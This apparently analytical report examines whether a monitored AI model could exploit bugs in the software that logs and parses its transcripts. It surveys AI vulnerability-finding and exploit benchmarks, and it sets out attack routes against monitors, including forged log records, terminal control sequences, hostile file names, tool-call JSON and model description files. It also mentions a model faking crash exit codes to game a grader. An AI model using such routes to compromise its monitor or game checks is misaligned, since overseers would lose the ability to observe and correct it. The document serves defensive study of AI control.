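### What narrows a text channel

The software that runs a language model typically replaces invalid bytes in the model's output with a standard substitute character before the output reaches the transcript writer. This keeps many inputs that would test a decoder's error handling from reaching the monitor.

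JSON imposes a second restriction. The transcript writer puts a backslash before every quotation mark and backslash in the model's text and replaces control characters with printable codes. If the transcript writer does this correctly, the model cannot end its field early or begin a new record.

JSON escaping protects a reviewer only until a decoder restores the original characters. A reviewer who prints the raw JSON file in a terminal will see a harmless code in place of each control character, but if the reviewer's tool decodes the text first, the terminal may receive the control characters themselves. Escaping also leaves most of the characters used in web scripts and Log4j lookups unchanged, because they have no special meaning in JSON.

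Many collectors cut off very long fields, but these limits often don't prevent injection bugs, because the text needed to trigger one is often shorter than a sentence. The overflow that Witty exploited needed input only about as long as a short paragraph. A length limit can also introduce a bug if the collector cuts the text after escaping it, because the cut may split an escape code and leave the record malformed.

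Language models can also make copying errors. Suppose a model reproduces each character correctly with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent. It would write a 50-character string perfectly 95 per cent of the time, but a 2,000-character string only 14 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but long memory-corruption exploits are probably more fragile than short injections. An agent that can run code can largely avoid the problem by writing a short program to generate the string, checking the result and printing it to the terminal. The framework then copies the terminal output into the transcript without errors.

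### What widens it

Tool-call arguments give the model control of structure as well as text. When the arguments are written as JSON, the model chooses the field names, the nesting depth and the size of any numbers. It can also use JSON escape codes to produce characters that it could not output directly, including some that are not valid in any text. If the transcript writer stores the arguments as a string, the monitor may parse the transcript first and then parse that string to show the fields separately. The framework assembled the document for the first parse, but the model wrote the entire input to the second. The structured values that triggered the LangChain flaw could arrive this way.

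File names are another way around the restrictions. On Unix systems, a name can contain almost any byte, including line breaks, control characters and sequences that are not valid text. Programmers often forget this because names usually look harmless. The Barracuda attackers used the names of files inside an archive, and the Fluent Bit flaws involved the names of containers. An agent that can create files can choose their names, and a monitor that lists the files the agent changed has to process those names.

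An AI system can send its monitor the widest range of input if the monitor opens the system's files directly. MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, displays the description file that accompanies a trained model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33865* (2026) reports that a user could upload a description file containing a script. The script ran when another user viewed the file in a browser, and it could take over that user's session. An agent that trains models produces description files as a normal part of its work.

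Images, archives and compiled programs are not text, and reading them requires the complex parsers that made FireEye's appliance vulnerable. A transcript can still contain them, because standard encodings represent arbitrary bytes as letters and digits. The encoded files are plain text until the monitor decodes them, after which the limits on characters no longer apply. A monitor can avoid this risk by storing the files without opening them, but its classifier then cannot inspect their contents.

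The table lists the worst outcome for each class of bug in the running example and whether the attack depends on communication back from the monitor.

| Bug class | Component reached | Worst outcome | Reply or outbound connection needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups in logged text (Log4Shell) | Any program that logs the text with a vulnerable Log4j, such as the collector or store | Attacker's code runs in that program | Outbound connection for the best-known form; neither for the related crash |
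| Unsafe deserialisation | Decoder, or an evaluator that reloads recorded runs | Attacker's code runs there | Neither to create an object; a way out is necessary to steal secrets |
| Script in a log viewer | Reviewer's browser | Script changes records or creates accounts with the reviewer's permissions | Neither, but someone must open the log |
| Terminal control sequences | Reviewer's terminal | Reviewer runs the attacker's command; more plausibly, misses a hidden line | Neither, but someone must display the log |
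| Text that a pattern misreads | Any tool that searches joined-up log lines | Monitor attributes an action to the wrong source or acts on a false record | Neither |
| Regular expression that exhausts the processor | Collector, store or the filters before the classifier | Monitoring stalls, or the monitor skips the record | Neither |
| Memory corruption in a text decoder | Any decoder written in C or C++ | Attacker's code runs in the decoder | Neither for a crash; running code often requires an information leak, which usually means a reply |

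## How good are AI systems at finding bugs in parsing code?

AI systems have found previously unknown bugs in some of the most heavily tested parsers, including a 16-year-old bug in a widely used video decoder. A model with its monitor's source code, a private copy to test and several thousand dollars of computing time would have a good chance of finding a bug in the code that reads its output, unless that code was small and carefully written. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built these systems, and those companies equipped the systems far better than anyone is likely to equip a monitored model.

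### Why parsers suit this kind of search

The usual automated way to look for bugs is *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Parsers suit fuzzing because they have a clear entry point, often a single function that takes a block of bytes. A short program called a *test harness* passes each input straight to that function. Inputs are also easy to generate, because a fuzzer can make them by altering valid files. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes many open-source programs.

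The search also needs a crash oracle, a tool that detects when an input has triggered a bug, because a C program that writes one byte past the end of an array may keep running with no visible error. AddressSanitizer is one such tool. It adds memory checks to a program during compilation and stops the program at the faulty access. An AI system with such an oracle can try many wrong theories about a parser, because it can test each one and keep only those that trigger a detected error.

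Fuzzers do badly when random changes rarely produce valid input. For example, if a parser rejects any input without a correct header, most of the fuzzer's inputs never reach the code after that check. A language model can instead read the source code, work out what the parser accepts, and write an input that passes the check.

### Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google's Project Zero and DeepMind. In 2024 it found a memory-corruption bug in SQLite, a database engine that parses SQL commands. Google Project Zero (2024) called this the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory bug in widely used software.

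The team collected recent changes to SQLite and discarded the trivial ones. It then gave the agent one change at a time, with the developers' description, and asked it to look for related bugs that might still be unfixed. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, could browse the source code and run SQLite in a debugger. Its copy of SQLite contained assertions, which are checks that halt the program if one of the developers' assumptions is false.

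The agent's first test failed because it relied on a component missing from that copy. The agent found a built-in substitute, and a later test halted SQLite at an assertion. SQLite uses −1 as a special column number for a row's built-in identifier. One function treated −1 as an ordinary column number. In a normal build without the assertion, the function wrote to memory just before the start of an array.

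The agent relied partly on the crash oracle to understand the bug here. Before the crash, it had only a vague idea of the error it wanted to trigger, and the one it triggered was slightly different. Its explanation became precise once it saw where the program had stopped.

SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. Google then tried to find it again by fuzzing and failed after 150 CPU-hours, even with the relevant keywords in the starting files. This comparison somewhat overstates Big Sleep's advantage, because the fuzzer was poorly suited to SQL. Google's team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

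In July 2025 Google announced a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Big Sleep had found it with help from threat intelligence (information about attackers' activity), so it is hard to tell how much the agent contributed. According to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker had to be able to inject SQL commands to exploit the flaw. A monitor might well keep its transcripts in SQLite, but a monitored model's text should reach the database only as data to store, so the model would first need an injection bug.

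The most recent overall count for Big Sleep seems to be the 20 vulnerabilities that Google listed in August 2025. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names FFmpeg, which decodes video, and ImageMagick, which converts pictures. Other affected programs included printer filters and a tool for transforming XML, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. Much of this software is designed to read complicated formats. Google rated the flaws' possible impact from low to high and initially withheld details so that maintainers could fix the flaws.

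### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) for systems that find and patch bugs without human help. The organisers planted bugs in real open-source software. An earlier DARPA contest had used simplified programs in an artificial environment, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by AIxCC's winning team.

The most detailed account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which contestants and organisers wrote using the contest's database and the teams' code. Seven teams competed in the final in August 2025. Each had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and their systems ran for about 143 hours. The organisers wrote most of the bugs themselves so that a language model could not recall the answers from its training data, but they modelled them on historical bugs.

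Many of the targets resembled parts of a monitor. They included a widely used XML parser, libraries for reading PDF files and compressed archives, and Log4j. Twelve of the planted bugs were in Wireshark, a program that decodes network traffic for inspection, much as the ISS sensors did.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 planted bugs and patched 43. DARPA first gave the total number of planted bugs as 70, a figure some accounts still use, but later corrected it to 63. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, with 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. The systems found 86 per cent of the planted bugs, compared with 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA also says they patched 68 per cent of the bugs they identified, but that is the share of all 63 planted bugs. They patched 80 per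 cent of the 54 they found.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task, which covers patching and other work as well as finding bugs.

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, 12 in Java and 6 in C, but Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects. Neither source explains the difference, though work to confirm and report such bugs continued after the contest.

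Language models were only partly responsible for the 54. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the same bugs, and it found 34 of the 63. It found 30 of the 40 C bugs but only 4 of the 23 Java bugs, partly because the Java programs expected more structured input, such as XML. The fuzzer had an advantage over the contestants because the researchers pointed it directly at the harnesses that could reach a planted bug.

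The contestants found 22 bugs that this fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models, which could work out a file format from the source code and write inputs that followed it. The models could also write text that matched a regular expression, and inputs that still triggered the bug after the program had decompressed them or converted their characters. An attacker would face similar obstacles in a log decoder.

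For 15 of those 22 bugs, the organisers had shown the systems the code change that introduced the bug. A monitored model could get a comparable hint by reading the public change history of an open-source decoder, but it would not know which change to look at.

One target, a proxy program called shadowsocks, was especially close to the running example. The organisers planted five buffer overflows in a single function that parses JSON. They made the bugs in this program mostly easy to find, to test whether the systems could tell similar bugs apart and patch them. Several systems treated distinct bugs as duplicates. But three systems patched some of these bugs without triggering them, and some did this by recognising the same mistake elsewhere in the function.

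The contest is an imperfect measure of ability. Planted bugs may be easier to find than those that survive years of testing, and Zhang and colleagues think that a reliable system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three. But several systems lost points because of engineering failures. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crashed two of the leading systems. The systems also used models from early to mid-2025, and newer models are much better at this work.

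### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure for finding bugs with it. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible bug and runs the program to check whether the bug is real. It can also add debugging code or use a debugger. It finishes by either reporting a bug, with an input that demonstrates it, or concluding that there is none.

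A large project may have thousands of files, so the researchers first ask the model to rate each one from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or checks users' identities may get a 5. The researchers then start separate copies of the model on different files, beginning with the highest rated, so that they don't all find the same bug. A final copy reviews each report and filters out trivial ones. If someone applied this procedure to a monitor, the model would search the ingestion stage early.

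FFmpeg was a difficult test because researchers had fuzzed it for years and written papers on how to do it. The model found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. Each frame of H.264 video consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The table's entries cannot exceed 65,535, which FFmpeg also uses to mean "no slice", but the counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. In a frame with an abnormally large number of slices, a real slice can therefore be numbered 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty table entry for a neighbouring block and writes outside its memory.

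Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so normal use would never reveal the FFmpeg bug. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds and they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A log decoder could have a similar flaw if, for example, it stored its count of fields or nested lists in too few bits.

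The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. The model also found vulnerabilities in the decoders for other video formats. A similar search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It found a 27-year-old bug in the code that handles network connections, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

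Anthropic chose to describe these successes, so a broader internal test gives a better idea of how often the search works. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, and graded the worst crash from each run. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, or about one for every twelve entry points. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused between 250 and 275.

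If a monitor exposed ten such entry points, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of crashing in a single run, the chance of at least one crash would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. The figure for a real monitor could be very different. Its parsers may share code, which would make the results less independent, and a mature JSON decoder may be safer than the average project. Repeated runs would raise the chance of a crash, but some crashes would come from inputs that the monitored model cannot send.

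Outsiders could check little of this when Anthropic published it, because more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will let readers confirm later that the company had them at the time. Mozilla has since provided some outside support, finding more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos, according to SecurityWeek.

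### A 21-year-old bug in a text format

In May 2026 the security company Calif described a bug that Claude had helped it find in `unserialize`, PHP's deserialisation function, which reads a format made largely of text. According to *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026), Calif gave Claude about 20 old security advisories on this function and had it sort them into recurring types of mistake. Calif turned the result into reusable instructions for the model and used them to search PHP 8.5.5.

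The bug involved the table in which `unserialize` records the values it has read. The function needs this table because saved data can refer back to earlier values. Some objects have their own code for rebuilding themselves, and this code may call `unserialize` again. PHP normally gives the inner call a separate table, but one part of the program omitted the step that ensures this, so the two calls share a table. The shared table can still list a value after PHP has released the memory that held it. A later reference to that value then reads memory that may contain something else, which is a common kind of memory corruption called a *use-after-free*.

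The omission dates from 2005. PHP's developers fixed similar mistakes in 2015, but only in individual components, and they missed this one. An attacker could trigger the bug remotely only if the target program contained an unusual type of object, and Calif had found no real program that did. Since 2017, PHP's maintainers have declined to treat memory bugs in `unserialize` as security issues, because they consider the function unsafe for untrusted data anyway. A monitor that reads JSON would have no reason to use `unserialize`.

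For monitors, how these bugs were found matters more than the bugs themselves. Big Sleep started with a recent code change, and Calif started with a family of old bugs. In both cases the model looked for a known kind of mistake in a new place, which is easier than an open-ended search. Security advisories for popular log collectors and decoders are public, so a monitored model may have been trained on many of them.

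### Larger searches in 2026

Several organisations have since reported results on a much larger scale. AISLE, a security company, claims that its AI system discovered all twelve vulnerabilities announced in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), the company also claims credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received catalogue numbers for 2025. Many people had examined OpenSSL closely after Heartbleed, so the record is impressive if AISLE's account is right.

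Google built Gemini-based agents to search the code of its Chrome browser for bugs. *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026) reports Google's claim that it fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. SecurityWeek reports that the total for the year had passed 1,800 by late July. One of the bugs had been in Chrome for 13 years and could help an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Chrome contains many parsers, but these totals cover the whole browser, so they don't show how many of the bugs were in parsing code.

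Vulnerability reports have also increased overall. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July, close to its total for all of 2025, and attributes the increase to AI. Attackers are also automating the search for vulnerabilities. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, describes a system that Google found on an exposed server. The system looked for vulnerabilities by comparing software before and after security updates.

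### False alarms and bugs that don't crash

A convincing vulnerability report can be wrong. In 2025, several software maintainers complained about receiving bug reports that AI systems had made up, according to Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025). Checking such reports takes time, and a monitored model with no one to check its findings would have to do so itself.

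For memory errors, a crash oracle nearly eliminates false positives. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all were real. They also had no false positives in FFmpeg. But a real bug may still be unimportant, so Anthropic hired security professionals to review the reports. Across 198 cases, the reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model 89 per cent of the time and were within one level of it 98 per cent of the time.

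A system can still make mistakes when using an oracle. For most AIxCC teams, more than 80 per cent of the inputs submitted as proof of a bug were valid, but for the third-placed team the figure was only about 62 per cent. Systems also threw away valid discoveries. One planted bug caused a crash only on the second execution, so systems that ran each test once rejected inputs that did trigger it. A log decoder that runs for weeks could have bugs of this kind, since an early record may affect how it handles a later one.

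Logic bugs are harder to confirm because the program does something its developers did not intend, such as accepting a forged record, without crashing or touching forbidden memory. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview finds many such bugs, including ways to log in without a password, but acknowledge that their near-perfect method for checking memory bugs doesn't work on them. Most of the injection bugs that could affect a monitor are hard to confirm for the same reason.

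AIxCC included a small test of how well AI systems judge bug reports. The organisers sent the teams 13 alerts from a conventional code scanner, of which eight were correct and five were false. Two of the systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got nine and ten right, while a system that called every alert correct would have got eight. Thirteen alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, and current models would probably do better, but the result suggests that the systems depended heavily on being able to run a test.

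Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has built a system aimed largely at injection and access-control bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026), the system's AI agents first find every place where outside input enters a program, then gather the relevant code and propose vulnerabilities. Several more agents debate each proposal, and another sorts it as confirmed, disproven or rejected. Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce every confirmed finding and throw out those they can't.

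Mandiant says the system found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days during an investigation of a source code theft. Over ten months it produced tens of thousands of findings, which led to 12 catalogued vulnerabilities in public software and about a dozen more awaiting disclosure. These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because flaws in companies' private code normally receive no catalogue number. Mandiant has not said how many findings its consultants rejected, which would be the most useful number for judging how an unsupervised model might perform.

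A private copy of the monitor could replace the human reviewer for some injection bugs. To test whether a piece of text would forge a log entry, a model would only need to send it to the copy and check whether an extra record appeared.

### What the systems had to work with

Every search in the table below began with source code. Source code may not be essential, since Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview has also found vulnerabilities in closed-source programs after reconstructing approximate source code from the compiled version. In those cases, the model still had the compiled program to study and test against.

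The limited number of runs may be a more serious obstacle. Anthropic's researchers could start hundreds of copies of their model and wait for one to succeed. But a monitored model usually has a single task and a limited budget, and its commands appear in its transcript. A coding agent that spent hours running a JSON decoder in a debugger would attract attention unless its job was to work on that decoder.

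| Search | Source code and hints | Program it could run | Test harness | How it confirmed a bug | Runs or time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2024 | Source code and recent changes | Yes, in a debugger | None reported; it used SQLite's command-line program | Failed assertions and crashes | Not published | Not published |
| AIxCC finalists, 2025 | Source code and, for some tasks, the change that contained the bug | Yes | Yes, for every scored project | Crashes, with tools such as AddressSanitizer | About 143 hours | Up to $135,000 per team; about $152 per task |
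| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg, 2026 | Source code | Yes | None reported | AddressSanitizer | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, 2026 | Source code | Yes | None reported | Not stated for this search | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 |
| Calif on PHP, 2026 | Source code and lessons from about 20 old advisories | Yes, at least to confirm the bug | None reported | A working demonstration | Not published | Not published |
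| Google's agents on Chrome, 2026 | Source code, its full history and developers' security notes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google AI Finds Sandbox Escape Bug in Chrome's Codebase* | Not stated | Not stated | Included review by a separate "critic" agent | Repeated runs, number not published | Not published |
| Mandiant's system, 2026 | Source code and rules written by consultants | Not stated for the agents | None reported | Agents' review, then reproduction by a person | Ten months of use | Not published |

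## How often does a bug an AI finds become a working exploit?

Most bugs that AI systems find never become working exploits, but the share that do rose sharply in 2026. In a broad search of open-source software, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took full control of about one in sixty of the targets it could crash. When researchers gave it serious bugs that were already public, it built exploits for roughly half of those it could trigger. Modern defences stopped many of its attempts, and it never managed to exploit the Linux kernel remotely.

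### From a crash to control

A crash shows only that an input made a program mishandle its memory. To take control, an attacker usually has to choose what the bug writes and where, learn enough memory addresses to target that write, and redirect the program to instructions that do what the attacker wants. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a bug might only write zeros, or write them somewhere harmless.

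Anthropic grades progress from bug to exploit on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to full control over which instruction the program runs next. It used the scale in its test on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, the earlier model, reached the third tier once and went no higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers and a handful in the third and fourth, and it reached the fifth tier on ten fully patched targets.

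Ten successes in 7,000 is a low rate, but the model had only one run at each entry point, and some of the crashes probably came from bugs that nobody could exploit. The result still suggests that a monitored model would be far more likely to crash its monitor than to take it over.

Anthropic's Firefox test shows the change between models more clearly, because both models started from known crashes. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts Mythos Preview's success rate at 72.4 per cent of 250 trials. It adds that Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other protections, and that nobody had independently replicated the test. Anthropic's system card says the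 model kept converging on the same two vulnerabilities from different starting points, so its successes were less varied than they might appear.

### Bugs that Mythos Preview did not exploit

The 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg's video decoder is a real vulnerability, but it has little obvious use because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

Another flaw was in a virtual machine monitor (unrelated to AI monitors), which is software that runs several simulated computers on one physical machine and keeps them apart. The developers had used a memory-safe language, but the bug was in a marked section where such languages let programmers handle memory directly. It let a hostile simulated computer write into the memory of the program hosting it. Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily use this to crash the host, but Mythos Preview couldn't produce a working exploit.

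Mythos Preview found a number of bugs in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write out of bounds, and many of them could be triggered over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. Mozilla likewise reported that some of Firefox's hardened components held up against the model.

Mythos Preview did much better against Linux when it could already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. It built nearly a dozen exploits that combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to gain full administrator rights. Separately, the researchers gave it 100 known kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day to build and cost under $2,000.

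A local user can call the kernel repeatedly, arrange its memory and observe the results, whereas a remote attacker can only send data and read whatever comes back. A monitored model is closer to the remote attacker, and if its link to the monitor is one-way, it gets no replies either. Mythos Preview has built a remote exploit, for the FreeBSD operating system, whose kernel does not randomise its load address. But its successes as a local user are weak evidence of what it could do to a monitor through a transcript.

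### Tedious work and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make exploitation tedious from those that make it impossible without some further advantage. The first kind uses up an attacker's time and patience. An example might be an unusual memory layout that an attacker has to map by hand. The researchers expect these defences to weaken considerably, because a model can do long, boring work quickly and many copies can work at once.

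Their examples of hard barriers are KASLR and a rule called W^X, under which a program can write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. An attacker needs an information leak, not just more effort, to find the addresses that KASLR hides. At least one of the Linux exploits used a separate vulnerability to get past KASLR.

Even a hard barrier can therefore fail if an attacker finds enough bugs, and whether a defence is hard or merely tedious may depend on the attacker. Some agents have beaten address randomisation by guessing the few bits of an address they didn't know. This is tedious for an attacker who can restart the target and guess again, but a monitored model with only one attempt would have to guess right the first time.

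### Tests on known bugs

Two groups published larger tests of exploitation in May 2026. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 from ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 from V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each one, an agent received the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours to turn that input into an exploit that retrieved a secret from a running copy of the target. It could interact with this copy repeatedly and reset it.

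With the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 vulnerabilities and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful cases with defences such as address randomisation switched on, the totals fell to 45 and 21.

The ordinary programs are the best comparison for a log decoder, because many of them are built to read complicated files or messages. Mythos Preview exploited 107 of these 520 bugs without defences and 25 (about 5 per cent) with them. The 5 per cent figure is a rough guide to the chance that a model which has found a memory bug in a decoder can also build an exploit for it, the fourth of the six conditions for an attack on a monitor. It may be too high for a monitor, because the agents could observe the target's replies and try again, or too low, because each agent had a single two-hour session. In a six-hour test without defences, Mythos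 Preview was still exploiting more bugs after the first two hours.

An attacker can also use a different bug from the one it started with. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 cases, but in 69 of them it used a different vulnerability, often a more useful one it noticed in nearby code. Wang and colleagues did not count those 69 cases as successes. Learning that a particular bug in a decoder is hard to exploit should therefore not reassure an operator much.

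Wang and colleagues describe in detail one exploit of a bug that at first looked harmless. GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed only a special test version of V8, while the normal version reported a harmless error. The agent worked out the underlying bug, used it to read slightly beyond an object in memory, extended this to reading memory anywhere in the program, and then ran its own command. When the researchers switched the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer do this.

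Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to tests that switch defences off, because doing so changes the skill being measured. They left the defences on and used 41 known V8 bugs. Each agent received the patch that fixed the bug and had three tries of up to 300 steps. Lee and Brumley also recorded how far each agent got:

| Model | Triggered the bug | Gained useful control inside V8's sandbox | Reached memory outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
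|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox stopped almost every model that was publicly available at the time, though GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one bug when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox in 21 of the 35 cases in which it had gained control inside. Its attempts cost about $204 each on average.

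Mythos Preview also built an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a V8 bug whose published exploits worked only some of the time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that reliability is often critical because an attacker may get only one attempt. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the approach Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

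In June 2026 Anthropic tested how quickly its models could work backwards from a security patch to an exploit, using 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the Firefox bugs and exploited 8 in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, triggered 11 and exploited 2. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser.

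The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The models had only the compiled files from before and after each patch, an approximate reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 bugs and turned 8 into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 built most of the necessary pieces in several trials but never combined them.

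The success rates in these tests are far higher than the one in sixty from Anthropic's broad search, mainly because the model started with more serious bugs and could use the patches to locate them. Browser and operating-system developers had already judged these bugs serious enough to fix as security problems, whereas the broad search counted any crash. The higher rates are therefore the better guide for a monitor that runs an outdated decoder with a published security flaw. If the monitor's operators keep it up to date, the one-in-sixty rate is the better guide.

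All these tests measure what models can do when someone directs them to attack and their developers have relaxed the usual safeguards. Wang and colleagues also restored OpenAI's default filters, which blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model made no progress towards an exploit.

### An injection exploit in WordPress

Nearly all of these results concern memory corruption, but injection bugs may be a more practical route into a monitor. *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, published by the security company Searchlight Cyber in July 2026, describes an AI-built injection attack on WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites. The researcher Adam Kues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the full WordPress source code and told it to look for a way to take over a typical site without logging in. In just over ten hours,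 the model produced a complete exploit, which the company named wp2shell. Kues estimates the cost at $25, based on the share of his monthly subscription that it used.

The underlying mistake was in a feature that bundles several requests into one. WordPress checked all the requests before carrying them out, tracking them in two lists that should have matched entry by entry. A malformed request added an entry to only one list. After that, WordPress could check a request against the rules for one operation and then carry out a different operation with it. This created an injection bug, which let an outsider put unchecked text into a database query and read the site's database.

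WordPress does not store passwords in a readable form, so reading the database was not enough to take over a site. Kues asked the model whether it could go further, and about four hours later it had found a way to become an administrator. It used the injection to make WordPress treat fake records as real, then combined several ordinary features that relied on those records. Kues writes that he took much longer to understand this part than the model took to create it.

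Two other security companies reproduced the attack within days. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, WordPress has fixed the two vulnerabilities involved, and attackers have used them against real sites.

Like other injection bugs, wp2shell was unaffected by address randomisation. The requests were ordinary JSON text, the format in the running example. Log collectors often handle records in batches, so one that checks a batch and then processes it in a separate step could contain a similar mistake.

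However, the model had considerable help from access to all the source code, a human who chose the target and suggested the next goal, and a test site that answered its requests. The $25 covers only a successful search. Searchlight Cyber does not say how many similar searches of other software failed, so the average cost per exploit could be much higher.

### Newer models

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced the WordPress exploit, one level lower, at High.

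GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model needs the right tools and access to do so.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The second figure is probably a better guide to its ability on unfamiliar bugs, because the model may have seen patches or exploits for the older ones during training. Its reported score on ExploitGym was 42.4 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for Mythos Preview in the original test without defences, although the conditions may have differed.

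Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, also found a large improvement. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware with no planted bugs. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several zero-days, but it did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges or any in the most difficult category.

### Have models attacked their own monitors this way?

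In all of these tests, the researchers gave the model a program other than its monitor's parser to attack, so the results cannot establish whether a model could exploit that parser. In 2026, more than one AI laboratory reported that agents under test had entered real outside systems. An agent can do that without exploiting the software that records it, so these reports do not by themselves establish that a model has exploited its monitor's parser, and it is still unknown whether any model has.

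An early version of ExploitBench had a weakness fairly close to a parser bug in a monitor, because its grading software relied on a value that the model could choose. The software decided whether a submitted program had crashed partly from its exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. A model could fake a crash by making its program return the number that a real crash would produce. Lee and Brumley removed this option and had a separate program check the transcripts for other signs of cheating.

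## How much could a model know about its monitor's software?

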